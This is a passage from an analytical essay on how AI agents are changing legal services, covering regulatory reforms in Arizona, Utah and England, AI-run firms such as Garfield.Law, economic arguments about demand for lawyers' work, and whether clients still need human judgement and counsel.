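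The argument against the rules is that they protect only people who can get a lawyer. Debt claims are the clearest example. American creditors filed about 4 million debt lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993. More than 70% of the people they sue lose by default because they don't respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but one box asks about "laches", a term few non-lawyers would recognise for a defence based on the creditor's delay.

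Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people fill in the form. It worried that this might count as unauthorised practice of law, so it asked a federal court to rule that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the help. The judge agreed and issued an injunction protecting the volunteers. New York appealed, and the appeal court threw out the injunction because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. The appeal court did not find that the volunteers' help had harmed anyone.

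The little evidence on harm comes from states that have relaxed their rules. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reports that Utah's newly permitted providers had drawn eleven complaints by June 2022, about one for every 2,123 services. Six concerned possible harm from the legal service itself. Arizona had received no complaints about its new firms. These numbers are reassuring but limited, because clients who can't recognise bad advice won't complain about it. The numbers also predate current agents.

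The rules seem easiest to justify where a mistake is hidden and expensive, as in a merger or a settlement that can't be reopened. They are hardest to justify for a debtor who would otherwise lose without offering a defense. An adviser who was usually right would probably improve that person's chances, and under current law the alternative is often no adviser at all, which leaves nobody to answer for the outcome.

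### Where the rules are loosening

Arizona has gone further than any other US state in letting people other than lawyers own law firms, which it has licensed as "alternative business structures" since 2021. It granted 51 licences in 2024, bringing the number of active firms to 114, according to the state's *Committee on Alternative Business Structures Calendar Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). LegalZoom, which faced unauthorised practice suits for years, now has a licensed firm there, and so does the accounting firm KPMG. The state's Supreme Court has also approved a firm for Eudia, a legal AI company, according to a news story on Eudia's website.

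Critics warn that investors chasing returns will lower the quality of service and erode lawyers' independence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Arizona Is Modernizing Law with Alternative Business Structures*. An AI company can now own an Arizona law firm and keep the profits, but to address such concerns, the state still requires a lawyer to answer for the firm. When the licensing committee recommended Casium Legal in June 2026, it required the firm's compliance lawyer to audit its policies and procedures twice a year, as the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-99* (2026) records.

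Utah's rules went further, with a "sandbox" that lets approved businesses offer services that would normally break the rules while the state monitors them for harm. The Utah Supreme Court hoped the resulting innovation and competition would improve access to justice. Few companies used it to remove lawyers. LawSites' *Five Years After Reform Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) found no business in the sandbox running highly innovative software without a lawyer's oversight, and a committee report from the Utah State Courts (2026) found none in January 2026 either. The committee was still working on its recommendations that September. Meanwhile, the state has tightened its general rule. Under a law that took effect in May 2026, unlicensed practice is a crime, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 260* (2026).

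England has licensed law firms whose product is AI software. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms there, authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A user uploads an invoice, and the system drafts the letters, files the claim and prepares the papers for trial. LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm* listed Garfield.Law's launch prices as £2 for a polite reminder and £50 for filing a claim.

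The Solicitors Regulation Authority set limits on Garfield that reflect how language models fail. Garfield can't propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. The client therefore pays about the price of a cup of coffee and has a regulated, insured firm to complain to, which suggests that accountability doesn't have to be expensive.

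Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that clients started more than 600 claims in just over a year, and that Garfield recovered or resolved more than £500,000, roughly £830 per claim. Garfield won its first reported trial in 2026, when Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield had prepared the claim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. The case depended on an oral agreement, and a human barrister argued it.

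These figures also suggest that such a firm needs few lawyers. If a solicitor spent half an hour checking the documents in each of the 600 claims, the checking would take 300 hours, or less than eight weeks of full-time work. The rule that a solicitor must answer for the system's output still applies, but at this scale it creates work for one solicitor at most.

Other firms have followed. LawFairy assesses British visa applications for £149 using legal rules that people coded in advance, and generative AI only helps with the interface. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that LawFairy passes clients to outside solicitors, at a separate cost, when a case needs judgement. Hilborne (2026) reports in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* that a European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation plans to apply for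 an English licence in 2027.

The regulator is still worried about AI. *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (Cox, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator warned all law firms about invented cases and about putting client information into insecure tools. Daniel Lundqvist, a lawyer interviewed in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), stresses that it allows AI-led services only in narrow, standardised areas. So far the reforms have changed who may own a firm and how much of the work software may do, but none has removed the lawyer who answers for that work. The claim that the reservation will last looks right in that a lawyer will still have to answer for the work, but it seems much too optimistic about how many lawyers this will require.

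### Signing without checking

A lawyer who answers for thousands of documents can't read them all closely, and Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, questions whether reading them helps. He told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change what Garfield has written, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He sells the system, but he has a point, because once an AI is accurate enough, a reviewer can introduce more errors than they remove.

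If so, the lawyer's approval may only provide someone to blame. Mike Whelan Jr., whom Furlong cites, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the passengers, a person in this position takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The local lawyers whom a Mississippi court sanctioned over briefs they hadn't checked came close to this, although they could have refused to sign. This arrangement gives the client someone to sue but doesn't improve the advice. It is also a poor basis for a career, because clients who notice that the signature adds nothing will question the fee.

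Whelan replies that a lawyer's accountability has to rest on real expertise and judgement. For Garfield's claims, that needn't mean reading every letter. A solicitor who knows both small claims and the weaknesses of language models can decide what the system may attempt, test samples of its work, and withdraw it when errors rise. The ban on proposing case law is one such decision, and it probably prevents more harm than a tired reviewer would. This approach works less well for a merger, because there is no long run of similar deals to sample. The lawyer therefore needs to understand the particular contracts well enough to disagree with the agent.

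Complaints procedures will also have to adapt. Sönke Lund, another lawyer in Thomas's article, doubts that they are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. A client who complains about bad advice usually has to show that a lawyer fell below the standard of a competent one. If software gave the advice, the client would instead have to show that the firm should not have let it handle that kind of case. To do that, the client would need the software's test results and error records, which only the firm holds.

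## The argument that cheaper law means more work for lawyers

Garfield's clients have started more than 600 debt claims, and one solicitor could check them all in under eight weeks. If other legal work goes the same way, the number of lawyers will hold steady only if people buy far more of it. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, an essay in the online edition of the New York University Law Review, argues that they will. The essay builds on William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that England burned more coal after James Watt made steam engines more efficient, because factories found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Chang expects people to buy more legal work as it gets cheaper.

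### Four sources of extra work

The first source of extra work is lower prices. A business that now sends only its most valuable contracts to a lawyer might send them all, and a buyer with a defective product might pursue a claim that isn't worth the fee today. Lawyers would also accept jobs they now turn down as unprofitable.

The second is unmet need. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans received inadequate or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Chang accepts that a poor family may still be unable to pay a lawyer whose fee falls from $250 to $25 an hour, so much of the new help would have to come from legal aid organisations with fixed budgets. If AI cut the labour in a tenant's defence by 80%, a clinic could represent five tenants for the cost of one.

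That would be a large gain for tenants, but the clinic would employ the same number of lawyers as before, and might need fewer. Organisations funded by the corporation turn away 49% of nearly two million requests a year. With five times the capacity, they could take on about two and a half times as many requests as they now receive. Requests would have to rise to that level to keep the present staff busy, although the 92% figure suggests that such a rise is possible.

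Rising standards are the third source of extra work. When the Lexis database made legal research faster in 1973, lawyers did more thorough research instead of billing fewer hours, and clients and courts came to expect it. Word processors led to longer documents. Software for searching electronic records led to larger searches and a new legal specialty.

Finally, AI creates new tasks, such as writing instructions for agents, checking their work and overseeing their use. Chang cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimate that new tasks raised demand for labour across the American economy by about 0.47% a year between 1947 and 1987. At that rate, new tasks would take about 150 years to double demand, whereas agents could cut the labour in a contract review by more than half within a few years. New tasks also create jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply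 than machines, and agents can already do some of the checking.

Chang adds that cheap compliance could lead to more regulation, because governments hold back partly for fear of burdening businesses. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, were 328 pages long and came after pollution control had become cheaper. Lawyers benefited from those amendments, but if software made compliance cheap enough for governments to add more rules, it would probably also do most of the work those rules required.

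### How much demand would have to grow

Whether total hours rise or fall depends on how strongly clients respond to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy. Suppose agents reduce the lawyer time in each piece of work by a factor *k*, and the price falls in step. If the elasticity is *e*, clients buy *k*ᵉ times as much work, each piece takes 1/*k* of the time, and total hours change by

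*k*ᵉ ÷ *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1).

If agents make the work four times faster, lawyers' hours halve at a demand elasticity of 0.5, stay the same at 1, and double at 1.5. A company that has lawyers review 100 contracts a year would need 400 reviewed to keep the lawyers' hours the same, and it may not sign that many.

Chang cites the economist James Bessen's point that automation's effect on jobs depends on this elasticity, but doesn't estimate it for legal services. Without an estimate, the essay shows how legal work could grow faster than productivity, but not that it will.

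The energy research in the essay suggests that cheaper law would mean less work for lawyers. A 2016 review found that extra consumption typically cancels 20% to 40% of the energy savings from more efficient machines. In oil markets, price effects cancel another 20% to 30%. Jevons's result, a rise in total consumption, requires more than 100%, and a 2007 survey by Steve Sorrell concluded that this may be rare. For small improvements, the cancelled share roughly equals the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.4, cutting the time each legal task takes to a quarter would reduce lawyers' total hours by 56%. Chang's best modern example of demand that keeps pace is road traffic, which grows almost one for one when a city widens its motorways.

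Legal work could respond more strongly than energy use because so much legal need goes unmet. Chang cites a figure from a 2020 podcast that 77% of potential demand for legal services never reaches a lawyer. If that is right and all of this demand came to market, legal work would grow to about 4.3 times its current volume. That would roughly offset a fourfold cut in the labour each task takes, but not a tenfold one.

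Clients must also differ in how much more legal work they buy when it gets cheaper. The buyer of Crestview won't buy a second software company just because its lawyers charge less, since their fees are small beside a price of $458 million. But a landlord with a hundred unreviewed leases might well have them reviewed if the price fell.

The formula holds only if clients receive the whole saving. If a fourfold cut in labour only halved the price, then even at an elasticity of 1.5, demand would rise to 2.8 times its original level and hours would fall by 29%. Chang expects lawyers who use AI well to charge premium hourly rates. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lower prices will bring in new clients, since any rise in the rate offsets part of the price cut. Licensing and ownership rules could also keep cheaper providers out of the market.

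### When agents also check the work

So far, the price has depended only on lawyers' time. But an agent also costs money to run, and the price can't fall below that cost. Suppose a job now needs $1,000 of lawyer time and an agent can do it for $10, roughly what Gemini 4 Argon costs per task on Harvey's benchmark. The table shows what happens as the lawyer's share of the job shrinks.

| Lawyer time per job | Price | Jobs, at elasticity 1.5 | Lawyers' hours, at 1.5 | Lawyers' hours, at 0.5 |
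|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of it, no agent | $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one quarter | $260 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| one fiftieth | $30 | 192 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| one thousandth | $11 | 867 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| one ten-thousandth | $10.10 | 985 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

At the higher elasticity, automation helps lawyers for a long time and then hurts them badly. Once the agent accounts for most of the price, removing the last minutes of lawyer time barely lowers the price and brings in few new clients, but it still reduces lawyers' total hours. If agents also did the checking, clients might buy a thousand times more legal work, but lawyers would do none of it.

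The middle rows are generous to Chang's side, because nobody is likely to want 192 times as much legal work. At $600 an hour, $1,000 buys 100 minutes of a lawyer's time, and a thousandth of that is six seconds, which is long enough to click a button but not to read the document.

Chang would reply that agents won't get that far. Chang relies on a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review for the view that language models can't think like lawyers, and considers later versions unlikely to fix this. That was a reasonable view of the 2025 models. But the best scores on Harvey's test rose steeply between May and November 2026, so present weaknesses are a poor basis for predicting how much checking lawyers will do in ten years.

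### What happened to the bank tellers

Chang's main historical example comes from Bessen's research on bank tellers. Total teller employment grew after cash machines spread from the 1970s, though many people had expected tellers to disappear. The average number of tellers per branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%.

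These two figures don't explain the growth. Every 100 urban branches in 1988 had about 2,000 tellers, and 143 branches with 13 tellers each would have 1,859, or 7% fewer. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Chang also cites Bessen's count of 123,440 extra teller jobs between 1999 and 2009, so the growth was real, but something besides cheaper urban branches must have contributed.

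The number of bank tellers in the United States has since fallen by about a third. There were 502,700 in 2016, according to official figures reprinted by the careers website CareerPlanner, and 339,200 in 2025, according to *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a post by eSkill, which sells hiring tests. Banks cut their branches by 19% between 2014 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13% drop in teller jobs by 2035.

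Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, but customers still came to the branch for the rest. Online and mobile banking let customers skip the branch. An agent that drafts for a lawyer is like a cash machine, because the client still comes to the law firm. An agent that a client uses instead of a lawyer is more like a banking app. The teller example therefore supports Chang's argument only as long as clients keep coming to lawyers.

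### Disputes in which both sides have agents

Curl and colleagues make a similar prediction about the amount of legal work, but their argument is much less hopeful. They distinguish legal outputs, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement. In a dispute, the outcome depends partly on whether one side's lawyers are better than the other's. If AI lets both sides produce more, neither gains an advantage and each must do more work to get the same result, so cheaper documents don't make the outcome cheaper.

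Suppose two companies dispute $1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. Each does best by spending $250,000, and the odds are even. If legal work becomes four times cheaper, each still does best by spending $250,000, so both produce four times as many motions and expert reports and the odds stay even. A company that kept to its old output while the other quadrupled its own would have only a 20% chance of winning. Total spending doesn't change with the price, so demand for legal work has an elasticity of exactly 1. Real disputes can be more wasteful than in this model. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost each side $500,000.

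Curl and colleagues' main evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also multiplied them. One side could demand far more than it needed, and the other could hide the important pages among thousands of useless ones. Lawyers on both sides had reason to use these tactics, because the side facing higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. The average litigation costs that Fortune 200 companies reported for large cases rose 74%, from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

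Chang reads the same history as good news for the profession, and both readings can be right, because electronic discovery gave lawyers more work while their clients paid more for the same kind of result. Judges could have prevented some of this by limiting what the parties could demand. But federal rules require requests to be proportionate to the case, so cheaper searches may make judges more willing to allow large ones.

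Contracts show a milder form of the same pattern. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. The law professor John Coates thinks the extra pages are a useful response to new legal risks, while other scholars argue that shorter German contracts work about as well. Negotiators can also create value for both sides, so the work is only partly a contest. In the Crestview sale, a clearer consent clause might suit both buyer and seller, but each side's lawyers would still look for wording that favours their own client.

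The argument doesn't apply where there is no opponent. Nobody is trying to defeat a will while a solicitor drafts it, so a cheaper will of the same quality just saves the client money. Clients gain much more than lawyers, because people need few wills. If half the adults in a town already have one, demand can at most double, unless people update theirs more often. If drafting also takes a quarter of the time, lawyers' total hours on wills would fall by at least half.

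Even in disputes, the arms race protects lawyers only while their work gives a client an advantage. If agents write better motions than people, each company will spend its $250,000 on computing, or on the few human specialists who can still improve the odds. The courts may also stop the race. Curl and colleagues report law professor Yonathan Arbel's rough forecast that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Page limits restrict how much each side can file, and judges can hear only so many cases. Arbel calculates that even diverting all American civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Human advocates can't appear at more hearings than judges can hold, so a surge in cases would lengthen queues before it added many hours in court.

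### Jobs and fees in 2026

So far, agents haven't reduced the total number of American legal jobs. Legal services had about 1.237 million jobs in April, up 20,800, or 1.7%, in a year (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*). The sector added 5,100 jobs in June, its largest monthly rise in more than two years (Law360, *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'*), and another 2,400 in October to reach a record (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). But it has grown only about 5% in the 19 years since its May 2007 peak of just under 1.18 million (Best Law Firms, *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*).

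The Jevons argument depends on prices falling, and the evidence suggests that legal fees have been rising, so record employment doesn't confirm it. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than in 2023. Work could still get cheaper if each job took fewer hours, but firms that bill by the hour have little reason to pass the saving on. Bloomberg Law reported in 2025 that 39% of firms had expected AI to move them towards other ways of charging, but only 9% had seen this happen.

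Kirkland & Ellis, the first law firm to earn more than $10 billion in a year, is spending $500 million on an AI platform. LawFuel's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Bet Isn't About Speed* (2026) interprets this as a move away from hourly billing. A fixed fee would give Kirkland a strong reason to finish quickly, but clients would gain only if competition forced the fee down. If the fee stayed the same, clients would have no reason to buy more legal work, and Kirkland would need fewer hours to do the same work.

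Large clients may push harder for lower prices than firms do. AT&T is cutting its list of outside law firms, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). The company could be bringing work in-house or giving more work to fewer firms in return for discounts, so the cut is weak evidence for either. There is little evidence on how much work in-house teams have taken back. If they have taken back a lot, the monthly jobs figures would be misleading, because they count people who work in the legal services industry, where only about half of American lawyers worked in 2024. A lawyer who moved from a firm to AT&T would appear in those figures as a lost legal job.

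Official projections are also modestly positive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects lawyers' jobs to grow 5% by 2035, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026). The Bureau's previous two projections were 4% and 5.2% over a decade, so advances in AI have barely changed the outlook for lawyers, though they may have changed it for support staff. The Bureau's *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) reports expected growth of 1.2% in paralegal jobs in the decade to 2033. The next year's forecast, in its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, was for just 600 more jobs on a base of 376,200. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* projected a 6% fall in legal secretaries' jobs by 2034.

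These projections can't settle the argument, because they assume an answer to its main question, how fast technology will advance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes the historical pace, and the Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if the pace is much faster. The error can be large even without a sudden change. In 2016 the Bureau projected that the number of bank tellers would fall by 41,700 by 2026, but by 2025 it had fallen by 163,500.

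### More lawyers and fewer associates

The number of lawyers can rise while the number of junior posts falls, because agents save more of an associate's time than a partner's. Suppose a matter takes 20 hours of a partner's time at $1,000 an hour and 80 hours of associates' time at $600. If agents cut the associates' work to 20 hours and leave the partner's unchanged, the price falls from $68,000 to $32,000.

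| | Before | After, at elasticity 0.5 | After, at elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matters | 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Partner hours | 20 | 29 | 62 |
| Associate hours | 80 | 29 | 62 |
| All hours | 100 | 58 | 124 |

Partners get more work in both cases, and associates get less. Even with strong demand, where lawyers overall work 24% more hours, associates work 23% fewer. Associates would keep their current hours only if the elasticity reached about 1.8. The example assumes that agents save partners no time, which is unrealistically favorable to partners, but it shows why a growing profession could still have fewer jobs for beginners.

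Some firms have already removed those places. Pierson Ferdinand, which opened in January 2024, has no associates and uses Harvey and other AI platforms for much of the work they would do. It reached 300 partners in under three years, according to Artificial Lawyer's *‘Zero Associates’ Firm Pierson Ferdinand Hits 300 Partners* (2026). In August, a trial lawyer left Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, after 17 years to start a firm that LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm* (2026) describes as the opposite of the usual structure, in which many juniors support a few partners. These two firms are a tiny part of the market, and partners who join them mostly bring their clients with them. Their growth shows that experienced lawyers can work without associates, but not that clients are buying more legal work.

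Most large firms still hire juniors. Ropes & Gray, for example, is giving them 400 hours to learn AI, which would make little sense if it expected to stop employing them soon. Chang also cites National Association for Law Placement figures showing that a record 93.4% of the class of 2024 were in work ten months after graduating, and that recruitment by law firms was up by over 12% on 2023. Chang argues that a threat to lawyers' jobs would already have shown up in these numbers. But large firms usually choose their recruits about two years before they graduate, so many of those graduates had offers before ChatGPT existed. The first class hired by firms that had seen the agents of 2026 will not start work until about 2028.

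Firms that lose their junior work could try to replace it with more advisory work for the same clients. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins point out in *From up or out to up and out* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession) that others already do this work, including companies' own general counsel, the four largest accounting firms and new firms built around AI. A law firm that took up advisory work would compete for existing work as well as create more.

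## Judgement, counsel and the wish for a human

Law firms that hope to replace lost junior work with advisory work assume that clients will still want advice from a person. Defenders of the profession give several reasons why clients would, but often don't distinguish between them. In one sentence of *Honing legal judgment*, for example, Runyon (2026) credits lawyers with independent judgement, "fiduciary care" and a connection to human dignity.

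People make three separate claims for keeping humans in legal work: that agents lack judgement, that clients need a person to advise them, and that humans should make a legal system's decisions. Better agents could prove the first wrong, but the third is about values and could be right even if agents decided every case correctly.

### Do agents lack judgement?

The most careful argument about ability comes from a law professor and an economist, Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* It has three premises:

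1. Much of a lawyer's work consists of unscripted exchanges with other people.
2. These exchanges have no fixed structure, because a good response depends on who is speaking, what they want and how they feel.
3. A computer can do only work whose structure a programmer can write down as rules or software can learn from past examples.

Remus and Levy estimated that over roughly the next decade software would save lawyers about 5% of the time they spent advising, negotiating and appearing in court, compared with 85% of the time they spent sorting documents in lawsuits. Levy told Murphy, a legal journalist, that firms making full use of existing software could automate only about 13% of corporate lawyers' work.

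Richard and Daniel Susskind had argued the opposite in their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, which they summarise in a paper of the same name (Susskind and Susskind, 2018). They broke professional work into its parts and found many of them routine. They also reject the assumption that a machine must copy an expert's thinking to match the expert's results, which they call the "AI fallacy". They had made this mistake themselves in the 1980s, when they built a system that advised on English time limits for legal claims, using rules taken from the leading expert. They thought no computer could beat the best chess players, because those players couldn't explain their intuition. But Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching up to 330 million moves a second.

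They apply the same reasoning to judgement. Clients ask for a professional's judgement because they are uncertain, so what matters is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person. They cite a system that diagnoses skin cancer by comparing a photograph with 129,450 earlier cases. Those cases came with known answers, but a client deciding whether to sue a former business partner may be unsure what they want, and no set of past cases records the right answer for them.

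Remus and Levy's third premise has held up poorly since 2017. They grouped legal writing with advising and negotiating because arguing from precedent seemed too unstructured for software. Agents now write memos and briefs, and language models answer questions nobody anticipated. That doesn't show that they answer with good judgement, so three of Remus and Levy's own examples are worth checking.

In 2017, software could predict some court rulings but not how an opponent would react to a settlement offer. Research reviewed in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) found that language models can now negotiate over many rounds and infer from the messages what the other side cares about. It also found that people can exploit the models by persisting, and that models concede when a person would hold out.

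In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms that the pairs' own deals almost never contained. People who had this help rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not.

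The method works because a buyer can safely reveal an urgent deadline once the seller can no longer use it to raise the price. The parties to a lawsuit could do the same after agreeing a sum. For example, one could admit to needing the money quickly and the other to wanting secrecy. The experiment had no human mediator for comparison, and the model never had to bargain. It does show that a model, and not only a person, can learn from a short conversation what two people want. A lawyer's knowledge of the opponent could go into the agent's instructions, as in the Crestview deal.

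Remus and Levy describe a lawyer who watches a hostile witness's face and body language to decide how to continue the questioning. The Susskinds cite systems said to distinguish a joyful smile from a polite one. Remus and Levy reply that it is far harder to recognise the mixed emotions that people themselves can't name. The example depends on lawyers being good at reading faces, but neither pair reports how good they are.

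Much of questioning a witness doesn't depend on reading faces. An agent following the transcript could notice at once that an answer contradicts an email from three years earlier. Someone must then decide whether to press the point or let the witness go on talking, and a jury's reaction may matter more than the contradiction. For now, questioning witnesses remains a job for human lawyers largely because courts require a human advocate to do it. A better agent would advise that advocate.

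The evidence against agents is strongest when a client shouldn't sue. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), language models interviewed simulated clients in 461 situations based on Chinese and American court decisions. Legal experts rewrote each case as the client might tell it, so that on average about two-thirds of the facts differed from what the court record supported. The model could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo.

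The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that the experts wanted, and its memos dealt with 54% of the legal points. Models often adopted the client's theory. In one example, the model then asked questions likely to confirm the theory and put the unsupported conclusion in its memo. Models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, the ones who most need an adviser to press them.

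The test didn't include human lawyers or the models released since the middle of 2026. Lawyers don't always discourage bad lawsuits either, and one who bills by the hour earns more if the client sues. But a client who has already decided to sue can easily get an agent to agree, as the dispute over Graciela Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT suggests. This looks like a fault that training could reduce, so it is a good reason to keep a lawyer involved in 2026 and a poor one for predicting a permanent role. Marc Lauritsen, a lawyer who builds legal software, used to think that true judgement would mostly stay with people, but "now I'm not so sure", as he puts it in *Hey AI, What Are Lawyers Still Good For?*

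### Do clients need a person to advise them?

Jordan Furlong starts by assuming that the judgement argument fails. In LLRX's *Advocate, advise, and accompany* (2024), he imagines that within ten years AI does the work that once filled 80% of lawyers' billable time, and nobody needs to check it. He thinks lawyers would still have three roles. They would advocate, by standing up in public for a client; advise, because clients who know what the law is still ask "what do you think I should do?"; and accompany the client through the whole matter, an idea Furlong borrowed from a Catholic charity. He made the same case at a conference in March 2026. Above the Law's *Jordan Furlong's TECHSHOW Keynote* (2026) illustrates it with a legal team whose leader chose a book for a client every Christmas.

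Sherman Clark, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches similar conclusions from legal ethics. In *Trust Me* (2026), he expects AI to become better than lawyers at much of what they do. He thinks lawyers can still persuade people by understanding how they see the world, help clients work out what they want, and share the moral weight of hard decisions. By sharing that weight he means feeling responsible, which is separate from being liable for a loss. Much of his essay is about how this work would make lawyers better people, which may be true but gives clients no reason to pay for it.

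Michele DeStefano, a law professor at Miami, interviewed 50 in-house lawyers, law-firm partners and executives. TaxProf Blog quotes the conclusion that lawyers who last will stand out for their character, client focus and innovation. The interviews show what people in the business believe clients value, which may differ from what clients would buy if a good agent cost a few pounds.

Clients may value advice partly because a person gives it, but lawyers will keep the work only if clients value this enough to pay for it and the person has to be a lawyer. People who argue that counsel will stay with lawyers often leave out these conditions.

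A customer owes a furniture maker £40,000 but is nearly bankrupt, so the maker has about one chance in four of collecting the money, and suing would cost £15,000. The maker receives two identically worded letters advising against suing, one from a solicitor and one from an AI agent. If the maker knows that both sources are equally reliable, the solicitor's letter is no more likely to be right. If an insurer also covers the agent's mistakes, the maker could recover a loss caused by bad advice from either source.

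A person has thought about the maker's trouble before sending the solicitor's letter, and that could matter a good deal to someone giving up £40,000. But the maker would feel it mostly in the phone call afterwards, when the solicitor listens, admits that the result is unfair and says that other clients have made the same choice. The maker could use the agent's letter and have that conversation with an accountant, a business partner or a friend. A lawyer is a better companion in some situations, such as the night before a criminal trial, because the lawyer knows what the next day will be like. With an unpaid bill, the wish for a human is more a reason to talk to someone than a reason to hire a lawyer.

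Furlong's claim about advocacy has a similar weakness. He thinks that a person who stands up for a client signals that the client deserves a hearing, and that no computer can make this commitment. But professional rules weaken the signal. Clark quotes the American rule that representing clients doesn't mean endorsing their views, and Furlong says that an advocate doesn't personally join the client's position. A judge who knows that the advocate is doing a paid job may learn little from the advocate's presence.

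### What clients choose

The evidence about clients' preferences is mixed, and most of it is indirect. The best commercial example comes from Lawpath, an online legal service, which says in a Law Gazette article that there was little interest in a service that left customers alone with the software, and that it succeeded by adding advice and oversight from human lawyers. Lawpath profits from this combination, and its experience may reflect the software of the time more than a lasting wish for a person. Garfield's customers, by contrast, have started hundreds of debt claims through a service that offers little human contact.

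Surveys of clients support Furlong more clearly. Remus and Levy cite studies in which individual clients ranked trust and a close relationship among the qualities they most wanted in a lawyer. Prisoners cared less about a lawyer's skill than about whether the lawyer was honest, cared about them and spent time with them before court. But these clients were choosing among human lawyers, and they might have answered differently if they could have had both a more skilled agent and a kind person who wasn't a lawyer.

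Some apparent preference for people is a judgement about quality. When lawyers and law students rated documents as more correct because a label attributed them to a human, they were using authorship as evidence of accuracy. Authorship becomes weaker evidence as agents improve. The preference can reverse in blind comparisons, as it did when law professors chose AI answers over their colleagues'. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint scored below that of every AI model tested. This is weak evidence because it covers one expert and one problem, and written feedback still stressed empathy and context.

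Other people who seem to want a human want control. Yang and Nyarko describe a study in which more than 200 people could have an AI advise them or negotiate for them. They preferred the adviser, although they got better results when the AI negotiated. Both options were AI, so the study can't show a wish for human contact, but clients who feel this way would probably keep making their own decisions even if they stopped using lawyers. Some people may even prefer to tell a machine about an embarrassing matter. Yang and Nyarko cite research in which people feared judgement less from a machine interviewer, though a later study found that people disclosed about as much to a human.

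According to a review of their book on an LSE blog, the Susskinds answer objections about empathy and human interaction by pointing to the benefits of wider access. This is persuasive for people who can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no help, but it doesn't answer Furlong's point about clients who can afford both an agent and a lawyer.

This niche also takes up few of the hours that law firms bill. Remus and Levy analysed invoices from 2012 to early 2015 and found that the largest firms billed 9.3% of their hours to advising clients, while smaller firms billed 3.2%. Adding negotiation, court work and other communications raises the largest firms' share to 35%. If agents did the other 65% and demand stayed the same, one lawyer could do the remaining work of nearly three. The share may be higher for lawyers who practise alone, many of whom serve individuals, but the invoices don't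 cover them. Furlong accepts that these moments are rare in lawyers' work now and hopes they will become more common, but clients would have to buy much more personal advice for that to happen.

Clark accepts that some clients want only expertise, and that lawyers may soon have little to offer them. A company checking its supply contracts is probably such a client, but a parent in a custody dispute, a defendant facing prison or a founder selling a family business may want more than expertise.

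### Should people make the decisions?

Some decisions may need a person, whatever clients want. Curl and colleagues argue that judges and clients ought to understand what they decide or sign, which limits legal work to the speed at which people can take in legal documents. If an agent drafted 50 perfect clauses instantly, the client would still need time to understand how they affected its future interests.

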